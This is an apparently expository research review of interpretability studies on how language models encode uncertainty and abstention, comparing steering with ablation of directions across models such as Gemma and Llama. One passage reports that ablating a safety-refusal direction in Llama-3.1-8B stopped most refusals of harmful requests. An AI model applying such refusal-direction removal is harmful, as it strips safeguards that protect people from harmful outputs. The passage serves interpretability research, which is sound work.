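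These models had all been through further training, which Cohen and colleagues found makes uncertainty more uniform, so the comparison with base models is not exact. The comparison still suggests that the fitting method creates some of the apparent separation. The most plausible explanation is that models have one shared component plus features that help only on particular datasets. This also fits Cho and colleagues' finding that training on several datasets at once improved transfer. Some of the dataset-specific features, such as which topics the model knows less about, may not be uncertainty signals.

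### Verbal and output-based confidence

Comparing two measures on the same questions gives a more direct test for duplicate signals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested four models on 1,000 four-option questions. The models first answered without being able to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match actual accuracy, and then asked the model in a separate run how likely its answer was to be right. Later, the models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

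Output-based and verbal confidence correlated at 0.32 to 0.43. Output-based confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75 compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for verbal confidence. Yet in all four models, each measure improved the prediction of abstention when the other was already included. This held after controlling for the question's difficulty, its meaning and the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia.

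The pseudo-R² values for GPT-4o show how much the two measures overlap. Pseudo-R² measures how well a statistical model predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

| Predictors of abstention in GPT-4o | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Control variables only | 0.044 |
| Controls and output-based confidence | 0.153 |
| Controls and verbal confidence | 0.148 |
| Controls and both | 0.215 |

Output-based confidence alone adds 0.109 to the controls, and verbal confidence alone adds 0.104. Together they add 0.171, which is closer to the roughly 0.213 expected if the two were unrelated than to the maximum of 0.109 if they were exact duplicates.

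Two noisy measures of a single signal would give a similar result, so this does not prove that the model has two internal signals. Suppose a signal has a variance of 1 and each measure adds independent noise with a variance of 1.5. The correlation between the measures is then 1/2.5 = 0.4, about what the experiment found. One measure explains 40% of the variation in the signal, and both together explain 57%, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. Both measures together would therefore predict a decision better than either alone, even if the decision depended only on that one signal.

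The researchers trained linear regressions to predict output-based and verbal confidence from the residual stream activations of Gemma 3 27B. At the last token before the answer, regressions on layer 37 explained 58% of the variation in output-based confidence (R² = 0.58) and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. At the last token of the question, before the options, they explained none of the variation in either measure. The information therefore appears while the model processes the options, even though the model states its confidence only in a later run.

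*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes these two predictions as largely independent. The activations explained a further 27% of the variation in verbal confidence beyond what output-based confidence explained, and a further 45% of the variation in output-based confidence beyond what verbal confidence explained. But gains of this size follow almost automatically from the low correlation between the two measures. Output-based confidence alone explains only 0.37² ≈ 14% of the variation in verbal confidence, so anything that explains 39% must add about 25 percentage points.

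The same figures allow an estimate of how similar the two internal signals are. Once the activations were included, neither measure helped to predict the other, so the parts that the activations do not explain are close to unrelated. If both measures were noisy readings of the same internal signal, their correlation would be

√(0.58 × 0.39) ≈ 0.48.

The actual correlation in Gemma was 0.37. Dividing that by 0.48 gives a correlation of about 0.78 between the parts that the regressions could decode. So the internal signals overlap much more than the measures do, but they are not identical. Deleting the direction for one would probably weaken the other without eliminating it.

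Output-based and verbal confidence also develop differently from layer to layer. Output-based confidence became easier to decode all the way to the final layer, where R² reached 0.74, while R² for verbal confidence peaked around layers 37 to 40 and then declined. A single signal with two kinds of noise would not obviously produce this pattern, although output-based confidence is bound to become easier to decode closer to the output.

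The activations also contained information that helped predict abstention but that neither measure captured. The two measures together predicted abstention with an AUC of 0.72. After the researchers removed what the two measures could explain, the activations still predicted the remaining variation in abstention with an AUC of 0.77, or 0.75 after further controls for the probabilities of all four options. This extra information might reflect another form of doubt or a general tendency towards caution on certain kinds of question, but the researchers leave this open. It was not hidden knowledge of whether the answer was right, because a probe for correctness had an AUC of only 0.51 after they accounted for confidence. It was also not the decision to abstain, because the activations came from the run without the option to abstain.

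This leftover information may matter more for an ablation experiment than the relation between the two measures. A researcher could find directions for output-based and verbal confidence, delete both, and still leave much of the information that predicts abstention. The effect would be small even if the model normally used both directions, because the model would still have a different signal rather than a duplicate of the deleted ones.

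### Four kinds of uncertainty

Braun and colleagues classify uncertainty by its cause, distinguishing ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty, which covers doubt with no particular cause. They define a direction for each category from words, without using questions or labels for correct answers.

They begin with published lists of words that express uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" or "contradictory", and certainty, such as "doubtless". A separate language model sorts the words into the four categories. For each word, the researchers calculate which direction in a middle layer would raise that word's logit. They get this from the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final layer, measured over ordinary text. In each category, they average the directions of the uncertain words, subtract the average for the certain words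 and scale the result to length one. If these four directions are the columns of a matrix B, the final axes are the columns of

U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2).

This formula replaces the four directions with the closest set at right angles to each other. For instance, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the angle between them is 53 degrees, and the formula turns each outwards by about 18 degrees. The resulting axes are orthogonal whatever the model's representation looks like, so their being orthogonal is not evidence that the model has four separate signals.

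A separate experiment on Qwen3.5 better shows how the model represents these categories. Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts per category that avoid words about uncertainty. In one pair, a ledger and an audited statement give an account's opening balance, and the two figures either agree or disagree. The difference in means between the two versions pointed towards words in the model's vocabulary that fit the category, including "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence, and "cannot" and "unable to" for missing information. Random directions gave no meaningful words.

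The difference-in-means directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65 with each other. Noise from having only twelve pairs would tend to lower these figures, so the three categories have a good deal in common. If every similarity were 0.6, deleting the average of the three directions from a vector that points along any one of them would reduce its component there by 73%. Deleting only the ambiguity direction from a vector that points along conflicting evidence would reduce its component there by 36% (0.6²).

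Some of the common part may be a general signal of doubt. It may also reflect the prompts, because the problems in all three categories lack a single computable answer. Either way, the results fit a shared component with distinct additions better than four separate signals or four copies of the same signal.

To test whether the axes affect behaviour, Braun and colleagues steered Qwen3.5 along one axis at a time, at every layer between about half and 85% of the network's depth. Steering while the model read the prompt could make it hesitant and less confident even on simple questions. Steering along the ambiguity axis at selected tokens of the model's reasoning made it less confident in that passage. Each axis may therefore cause hesitant language. But the researchers built the axes from the directions that raise the logits of words such as "unclear", so steering along them should produce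 some hesitant wording even if the model does not normally use these directions to judge its own uncertainty.

Their combined score for detecting errors multiplies the alignment with the four axes by the average entropy of the model's predictions. Its performance suggests that the two measures carry at least partly different information. Among responses of similar length, its AUC was 0.68 to 0.71, which was 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than that of the better component in every model. As with verbal and output-based confidence, two noisy readings of one signal could also produce a gain this small.

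### Directions for ambiguity

Uncertainty about what a question means differs in principle from uncertainty about its answer. Statisticians call uncertainty that lies in the input aleatoric and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. For example, "Where is the bank?" could refer to a riverbank or a financial institution, and a model that has detailed information about both may still be unable to determine which is meant.

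Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions that respond to ambiguity. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewritten versions that have only one meaning, and computed a difference in means for each of four types of ambiguity. These include lexical ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, and syntactic ambiguity, where the structure of the sentence allows several readings. They then steered seven models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and asked them whether a sentence was ambiguous.

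They measured the model's answer as ψ = log P(Yes) − log P(No), and the effect of steering as the difference in ψ between a push towards ambiguity and an equal push away from it. If the direction only pushed the model towards "yes" in general, the effect would be about equal for the ambiguous and clear versions of a sentence, so they subtracted the effect on clear sentences from the effect on ambiguous ones. The difference was positive but weak, and highest in the lower-middle layers. Since they chose the layer that maximised this difference, some of it may be due to selection.

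The choice of layer weakly suggests that ambiguity and correctness have different representations. Cohen and colleagues found their best probes for correctness between half and three quarters of the way through the network, well after the lower-middle layers that Nikas and colleagues used for ambiguity. A model could plausibly detect that a sentence has two readings before it produces an answer. However, the two experiments used different models and methods, and Nikas and colleagues did not compare ambiguity directions with directions for uncertainty or difficulty. They acknowledge this and warn that they may not have isolated ambiguity itself.

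Their further results show how a useful direction can look more specific than it is. Steering along the ambiguity directions only occasionally improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Training the model while discouraging changes outside the space spanned by these directions worked better. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this training lowered the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.543 to 0.090. But the same training with a random space of equal size lowered it to 0.136, and ordinary training without the restriction lowered it to 0.127. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training itself, and the ambiguity directions account for at most a small additional part.

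### Different signals behind one decision

Suppose a model abstains when either of two signals is active, one for uncertainty about the facts and one for uncertainty about what the question means. On each of 100 questions where it abstains, one or both signals may be active. The table shows how many of these questions the model would still abstain on after a researcher deletes one or both signals.

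| Reason for abstaining | Questions | Factual doubt deleted | Ambiguity deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual doubt only | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Ambiguity only | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 75 | 0 |

Removing factual doubt prevents 60 abstentions, although the signal was present on 75 questions and would have been enough to cause abstention on each. Removing the other signal alone prevents 25, and removing both prevents 100. The interaction between the two removals is therefore 100 − 60 − 25 = 15, which is the number of questions where both signals were present. If the two signals were duplicates, the interaction would be 100.

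If the signals are different, the amount of redundancy a test shows depends on its questions. A test of only clear trivia questions would show none, because the ambiguity signal would never be active to compensate for the loss of the other. A test with many questions that are both obscure and badly worded would show a lot. The interaction would also be concentrated on the questions where both signals are active, which would not be expected if the signals were duplicates. Reporting only the average abstention rate would hide this pattern.

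Deleting a direction can also have a weak average effect when no question gives the model two sufficient reasons to abstain. If the direction captures only ambiguity, and ambiguity alone causes 25 of the 100 abstentions, deleting it will have a modest effect because the other 75 have other causes. Steering along the same direction could still make the model abstain on nearly every question, and the two results together would look like redundancy.

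### Neurons that adjust the output probabilities

Uncertainty also affects the output through components that do not distinguish between reasons for doubt. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes two kinds of neuron that change how concentrated a model's predictions are.

Entropy neurons, in the last MLP layer, write mostly along directions that have almost no direct influence on the logits. They make the final vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks all the logits and moves them closer together. If two words have logits of 4 and 2 and no other word matters, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits lowers this to 73% but keeps the words in the same order.

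Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is in text, which moves the prediction towards or away from general word frequencies. When the model is uncertain about the next token, this can shift its prediction towards common words. Both kinds of neuron can flatten a prediction, so they could partly substitute for each other in controlling entropy, but they are not duplicates because they use different mechanisms.

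Entropy neurons also show why confidence measured from a model's output is an imperfect guide to the signal behind its decision. An entropy neuron can change the entropy researchers use to label a question as sure or unsure without changing the ranking of the tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, the neuron can't affect whether it picks "abstain" at that point. A direction fitted to this entropy may therefore partly reflect late adjustments that don't influence the choice.

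### Shared machinery for answers and uncertainty

The components that produce an answer may also produce the uncertainty about it. *SCIURus* (2025) tested this with eight models and five datasets, most of which require recalling facts. The researchers disabled parts of each network and measured the effect on the accuracy of the answers and on the confidence that a probe read from the activations. Disabling the same parts affected both, and the paper concludes that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network as the correctness of its answers.

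We would expect some of this overlap even without a shared mechanism, because disabling an important early component disturbs everything after it, including whatever a probe reads. The match across many models and datasets makes an entirely separate uncertainty circuit unlikely for factual questions, but it doesn't show that every component involved serves both functions. It also provides little evidence about ambiguity, which need not depend on recalling a fact.

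Removing a model's uncertainty signal alone is hard when the same components also help it recall answers. Disabling an attention head that does both may make the model abstain less, because the uncertainty signal is weaker, or more, because it no longer recalls the answer. The two effects could also cancel, making the head seem to have no role in abstention.

Deleting a direction is more selective, since a component can write its answer and its uncertainty along different directions. But the answer also contains evidence about uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns internal scores of 3.0 and 2.8 to its two best candidates at layer 30. The gap of 0.2 means the choice is close, and the model writes this along a direction v. If a researcher deletes v from every later layer, those layers still receive both scores and could recompute the gap.

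The scores are a second source of information about the model's uncertainty, though they don't store a copy of it. To remove this information too, the researcher would have to change the gap between the scores, for instance by raising the first score to 6. That would change how strongly the model favours its answer as well as its internal signal of confidence. For this kind of uncertainty, it may be impossible to remove every source without also changing the knowledge that the uncertainty is about.

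Any experiment that deletes an uncertainty direction should therefore measure both accuracy and abstention, and should separately analyse the questions on which the model's preferred answer stays the same. If abstention falls on these questions while the scores of the candidate answers barely change, the deletion has affected the model's use of uncertainty more than its underlying knowledge.

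## What happens when an uncertainty direction is steered and when it is removed?

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* applies steering and ablation to the same uncertainty directions. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct factual multiple-choice questions and searched the residual stream for directions that track answer-logit uncertainty, which is high when the options' logits are close together. They then tested whether these directions also tracked the model's stated confidence and its choice to answer or delegate.

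The directions carried over to new datasets and to both kinds of judgement, and steering along them shifted delegation. The paper describes the evidence from removing them as "weaker and more selective", and concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary".

This conclusion allows for a second pathway for uncertainty but does not identify one. Ablation would also have a weak effect if the model made little use of these directions when it delegates. The difference between tasks is ambiguous too, because the model might have a backup on the less affected tasks or might not use the directions for them. The researchers conclude that the representation's effect on behaviour depends on the task.

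The steering result is more convincing because the directions came from ordinary question answering. A vector fitted to delegation might do little more than push the model towards the output "delegate". However, the researchers also found that the directions become associated with abstention-related words in the model's output vocabulary. Adding a large multiple of one could therefore raise the logits of those words and shift delegation without changing how uncertain the model is.

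### A weak ablation in Llama-3.1-8B

Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* also reports that ablation had a weak effect, this time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It distinguishes safety refusal, where a model turns down a harmful request, from epistemic abstention, where it declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Aaliyan computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from contrasting pairs of prompts, then removed one direction at a time, at varying strengths and layers, and checked both behaviours.

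In the setting where removing the safety direction worked best, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. Its rate of epistemic abstention went from 0.82 to 0.88, a change that was not statistically significant, so epistemic abstention does not seem to depend on the safety direction. These figures do not measure the effect of removing the epistemic direction, which was still in place.

Aaliyan describes the effect of ablating the epistemic direction as weak, even though a linear probe classified held-out activations at the selected layer with perfect accuracy. The same procedure removed a behaviour from this model when applied to the safety direction, so a general failure of the procedure does not explain the weak result. But the best layers for the two directions lie at different depths, and a setting that suits one may not suit the other.

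Deleting a difference-in-means direction removes nearly all the information that a linear probe could use at that layer and token. If the model still abstains after a complete deletion, it must be using something else, which could be information at other tokens or layers, a nonlinear encoding of the same signal, or a different reason to abstain.

Findings differ on how separate epistemic abstention and safety refusal are. Aaliyan found that their directions in Llama-3.1-8B had an average cosine similarity of only 0.049 across layers, with a maximum of 0.183. By contrast, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the two kinds of refusal share a dominant direction and that features specific to each kind emerge sharply in the final layers. Representations derived from safety refusals generalised better to knowledge-based refusals than the reverse.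 If Llama-3.1-8B had a dominant direction shared by both kinds of refusal, removing the safety direction should have reduced epistemic abstention, but it did not when Aaliyan tried it. The conflict could be due to the studies' different prompts or to the *Unified* study's control over how its models were trained.

### How the choice of prompts affects a direction

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, show how much the prompts matter. They computed separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, each from 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template and differed in one slot. For ambiguity, one prompt might ask when "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" came out, and the other might omit the year. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one.

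They then steered one layer at a time on 128 new pairs per category. In the middle layers, adding a direction made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random vectors had no effect. Each direction also affected abstention in the other categories, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that the directions share a component and that each also has a distinct part.

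When Itai and colleagues instead computed the directions from prompts in unrelated datasets, steering had a consistently smaller effect. Such a direction also picks up differences in topic and style between the datasets. This imprecision harms ablation more than steering. Suppose the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction the model uses. Ablating it removes only 0.5² = 25% of the real signal, and the experimenter can't remove more. Steering with α = 10 moves the real signal by only 5, but doubling α moves it by 10. Steering with a poorly estimated direction can therefore work well while ablating it has little effect, even if the model has only one uncertainty signal.

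### Deleting the signal for unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a successful removal in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that are active on names a model does not know. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each direction, they took the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracted the share of known names on which it was active. They kept the direction whose smallest difference across the four categories was largest. In Gemma 2 2B, this direction is active on the invented player Wilson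 Brown but not on LeBron James.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the direction at the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's message, the model refused to answer almost every time in all four categories. With the same intervention, it also refused to say where LeBron James was born. They had found the direction in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline such questions, so that training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

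To remove the direction, they edited the model's weights. From every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that writes along the direction. In the earlier toy model, layer 41 restored a deleted signal by writing (3, 4) to the stream, which has a component of 5 along v = (0.6, 0.8). After this edit the layer would write

(3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0),

and no other layer could put the component back either. The edited model refused far less often. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the direction plays a crucial role in refusals of this kind. They found similar but less pronounced effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

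The evidence for removal is less well controlled than the evidence for steering. The paper compares steering with ten random directions from the autoencoder, but it does not show what happens to refusals when a random direction is removed from the weights. Removing the direction also sets the component along it to zero instead of its average, which may push the model towards treating names as known.

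Steering changed attention as well as refusals. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B retrieve facts by attending to the last token of a name. Steering towards "unknown" reduced this attention, even for known names, and steering towards "known" increased it. The direction therefore influences both whether the model refuses and which facts it can retrieve, so a change in refusals after the direction is deleted might come partly from a change in retrieval.

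Removing this signal may have worked because of where it appears. It appears at the name, in the middle layers, before the model has composed an answer, so removing it also removes whatever later layers would have computed from it. Uncertainty in the answer logits depends on many other cues, so a direction fitted to that uncertainty may be only one of several signals the model computes from those cues.

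### Moving confidence up and down in Gemma 3 27B

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives the most detailed measurements of steering. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on the version of their questions that included the option to abstain. They built the steering vector from the confidence margin,

margin = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining),

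with both probabilities rescaled as before. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the vector would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers selected 25 questions with the largest margins and 25 with the smallest, and balanced the two groups by the number of the chosen option. Average confidence in the answer was 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group. The vector is the difference between the groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the length of a typical activation, multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time.

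On 500 new questions, Gemma 3 27B abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering vectors were at most 6% as long as the activation, while those used by Ferrando and colleagues were about twice as long as the activation. This makes the effect in Gemma 3 27B much harder to attribute to the vectors overwhelming the model.

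Steering had a larger effect on how often the model answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, and accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much less often than the answers the model gave when it answered least often.

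The vector may also contain more than confidence. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group, so the groups also differ in their tendency to abstain. The researchers chose this deliberately because they wanted a vector from the same situation in which they would apply it. As a result, adding the vector could promote the "abstain" option directly.

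### What the mediation analysis can show

The researchers tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which statistically divides an effect among the intermediate steps that might produce it. One step was a change in confidence, measured by how much steering altered the margin. The other was a change in policy, measured by how much more or less often the model abstained when it was equally confident in its best answer.

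The total effect of steering on the log-odds of abstaining was −0.82 per unit of steering strength. The path through confidence accounted for −0.55 (67% of the total) and the path through policy for −0.22 (26%). The direct effect was −0.32. These three effects sum to −1.09 rather than −0.82 because effects on log-odds do not add exactly, so the two percentages do not imply that other mechanisms account for only 7%.

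A larger problem is that the measure of confidence nearly determines whether the model abstains. The model always picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the margin (the best answer's probability minus that of abstaining) is negative. Without steering, these probabilities average 0.37 and 0.25. On a question with those values, the margin is 0.12 and the model answers. Any intervention that makes it abstain must lower the margin by more than 0.12, whether by reducing the model's confidence in the answer or by making the fifth option, abstaining, more probable.

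The analysis would therefore attribute much of the effect to "confidence" even if the vector only pushed the model towards abstaining. A better test would use a measure from a separate run, such as the confidence the model states under the same steering when it cannot abstain. The steering result does not depend on this analysis, and it shows that later layers respond strongly to a small change along the vector.

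Steering towards high confidence cut abstentions by three quarters but preserved the differences between questions along the vector. The experiment did not test deleting the vector, and this steering is the nearest equivalent.

### Subtracting a direction is different from deleting it

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) studied questions about a passage of text that may or may not contain the answer. Their abstract describes the interventions as adding and "ablating" a direction, but in the experiment they used negative steering, subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction at one layer and one token rather than deleting it.

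The candidate vectors were differences in mean activations between unanswerable and answerable questions, one for each layer and each of the last few prompt tokens. Each vector was added in turn, and the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" was kept. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this vector came from the last token at layer 16 of 32. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

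The results below are averages over the datasets. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

| Steering scale | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Without steering, the two models abstained on about 64% of unanswerable test questions with the same prompt, averaged over four datasets. Subtraction therefore had a large effect, but the abstention rate was still 17.4 points higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The original signal can still differ between the two kinds of question after a subtraction, so this remaining gap is not evidence of a second signal.

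Lavi and colleagues' steering scale is probably measured in multiples of the original difference in means. In that case, −1 would move an average unanswerable question to the level of an average answerable one, and −2 would move it just as far again. They describe the intervention as adding up to 2 units along a vector of length one, but in Gemma the component that separates the classes has values in the tens of thousands, so a change of 2 units could hardly affect anything.

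Lavi and colleagues also tested the direction as a detector of unanswerable questions. When they set a new threshold for each dataset, a direction from one dataset worked almost as well on the others as those datasets' own directions. It also worked on questions that have no answer for other reasons, such as matters of opinion, though less well on questions with a false premise. This makes it more general than many of the correctness probes that Cohen and colleagues trained, and a good candidate for a proper ablation.

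### Stated confidence and signals that change little

Steering can also change models' stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) applied steering vectors from base models to their instruction-tuned versions in three model families, including Llama and Qwen. The vectors still changed stated confidence, so instruction tuning had not eliminated the direction. Adjusting the steering to match an internal estimate of accuracy then brought stated confidence closer to the model's real accuracy. These experiments show that the direction can control stated confidence, but they do not establish that stated confidence depends on it without steering.

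Training may also change how much a behaviour depends on a direction. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with the uncertainty of its answers in a separate run. The two agreed better than chance in the pre-trained model, and further training improved the agreement. Training on the Delegate Game alone, with only "answer" or "delegate" as labels, also improved stated confidence. The directions for stated confidence and answer certainty were aligned, and intervening on them changed stated confidence but largely preserved answer accuracy.

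That last result rules out the objection that the interventions changed stated confidence only by damaging the model's knowledge. The study groups its causal tests as "interventions", so the result does not show whether adding and deleting a direction have equal effects. The training results suggest that comparing models requires care, since the same signal may influence reports strongly in one version of a model and weakly in another.

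Adding a direction does not always improve accuracy. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a 2026 paper on medical questions, reports a probe that distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.53 for the best of several simple uncertainty measures. In a test on 300 questions, the researchers steered only at tokens where the probe estimated less than a 50% chance of a correct answer. Accuracy hardly changed, and a stricter threshold of 30% did not help. This is not very surprising, because a signal that an answer is wrong need not contain the right answer. The same direction might still influence whether the model abstains.

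A forum study, *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, shows a similar gap for abstention, using only probes. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe identified whether a question was answerable with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Yet the model abstained on 24% of the unanswerable questions (252 of 1,032) and 27% of the answerable ones (641 of 2,337), so its abstentions did not follow answerability. A probe for correct abstention reached 74.1%.

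For unanswerable questions, the internal signal was slightly stronger on average when the model answered than when it abstained, the opposite of what one would expect if the signal drove abstention. However, the answerable questions came from existing trivia sets and the unanswerable ones included hypothetical and subjective questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the type of question. A small language model also decided which replies counted as abstentions, and the author checked only 15 of its decisions by hand. Still, in a model like this, deleting the answerability direction could leave abstention unchanged simply because the two are unrelated.

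### How often researchers have tested removal

The table compares the studies whose interventions are clear enough to classify. It includes Jalal-Kamali's experiment, although the direction in that experiment represents a tendency to sidestep a request and may not represent uncertainty. A dash means there is no result to compare.

| Study and model | Direction | Effect of steering | Effect of deletion | Scope of deletion |
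|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* | Answer-logit uncertainty | Shifts delegation | Weaker and more selective | The same residual-stream directions |
| Aaliyan, Llama-3.1-8B | Epistemic abstention | – | Weak | One direction, at varying layers and strengths |
| Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Unknown names | Almost 100% refusal | Large fall in refusals | Every matrix that writes to the stream |
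| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B | Confidence margin | Abstention from 28.2% to 66.5% or 7.0% | – | – |
| Lavi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B | Unanswerable questions | Abstention on these questions up to 96.8% or down to 19.4% | – | – |
| Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Ambiguity and missing knowledge | Abstention rises or falls | – | – |
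| Jalal-Kamali, Llama-3.3-70B | Sidestepping a request | From 40% to 86% or 0% | From 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5 of 50 prompts | All 80 layers |

Steering along an uncertainty direction changed behaviour in every study in the table that reports it. Only three of the six studies of uncertainty deleted a direction, with a weak effect in two and a large effect in the third. A strong effect from steering therefore does not always come with a weak effect from deletion. Only the study of delegation in Llama-3.3-70B reports both effects for the same uncertainty directions, since Aaliyan's result concerns only deletion.

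The two experiments that found large effects deleted the direction across the whole depth of the network. A direction deleted at only a few layers can reappear in later ones, which could explain a weak result. This is probably not the only explanation, since Aaliyan varied the layers and still found a weak effect on epistemic abstention.

The comparison also favours steering in two ways. First, an experimenter can add as much of a direction as the model will tolerate, but can delete only what is there. If the component along a direction makes up 5% of an activation's length, deleting it changes the activation by 5%. Ferrando and colleagues' steering vectors were about 40 times larger than that. The steering in Gemma 3 27B was closer to the size of such a deletion, so that model is well suited to a fair comparison.

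The second possible explanation is how the directions and layers were selected. Lavi and colleagues chose their direction because adding it had the largest effect. To compare steering strengths, Itai and colleagues used the layers where steering worked best. Neither group chose a direction by the effect of removing it. Directions chosen for strong steering will tend to have larger effects when added than when removed, even if the model has no redundant pathway.

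Lavi and colleagues' search also found two vectors that may be duplicates. They had the strongest steering effects and came from different layers and tokens. Adding their scores together to detect unanswerable questions raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 82.3 to 82.5 with adjusted thresholds. The second vector therefore added almost no information, as one would expect if both carried the same signal. However, the later vector might be computed from the earlier one, in which case deleting the earlier one would remove both.

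## Does confidence reach the output by more than one route?

Deleting a signal at one token leaves any copies at other tokens intact. Kumaran and colleagues traced stated confidence from token to token in Gemma 3 27B. Their experiments are the most detailed evidence so far that a model can pass an uncertainty signal to its output by several routes.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

Gemma first answered trivia questions. In a separate run, the researchers showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by a line break, a request to rate the answer and a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:". Each class began with a different token, so the first token after the colon identified the model's choice. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence separated right answers from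 wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71.

The experiments focus on two tokens, the newline straight after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt. The newline can draw only on the text up to that point, which includes the question and answer but doesn't mention confidence. Any confidence signal there must therefore arise before the model is asked for its confidence. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that there is no such signal, and the model computes its confidence at the colon from the question and answer. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the newline and later passes it to the colon.

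The steering results favoured storage. The researchers subtracted the average activation on 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average on 25 rated "Almost certain", using only correct answers. They scaled the difference to 6% or 15% of the length of a typical activation and added or subtracted it at one token in one layer. Steering at the newline raised or lowered stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The effect at the colon peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline. It also worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers excluded that token from later tests because it is part of the answer as well as a possible store of confidence.

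One experiment tested sufficiency by corrupting the answer tokens and then restoring the original vector at one position. At layer 25, restoring the vector at the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the token after it gave −1.4%. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the vector at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but this was bound to happen because the model computes its reply from that vector.

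Mean ablation of the newline only partly disrupted confidence, and the effect was again largest at layer 25. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that several layers may each carry some of the signal, or that other pathways compensate. A simpler possibility is that the model rebuilt part of the lost signal, because they ablated one layer at a time and the newline could still take in information from the answer tokens at layer 26 and beyond. The partial recovery in the patching experiment is similarly ambiguous because later layers still received information from the corrupted answer, so neither result establishes a second route by itself.

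To test whether the newline holds confidence or just the content of the answer, the researchers replaced its vector on one question with the vector from another, matching the two for length. A vector from a low-confidence question lowered confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions of equal confidence, which introduce just as much content from another question.

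The interventions were small. Newline vectors from different questions are nearly identical, usually with a cosine similarity of 0.998 or more. Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within this natural variation, but by their figures the stronger steering fell slightly outside it, at 0.992 to 0.994. Size alone can't explain the effect, because equally large changes at the next token did nothing.

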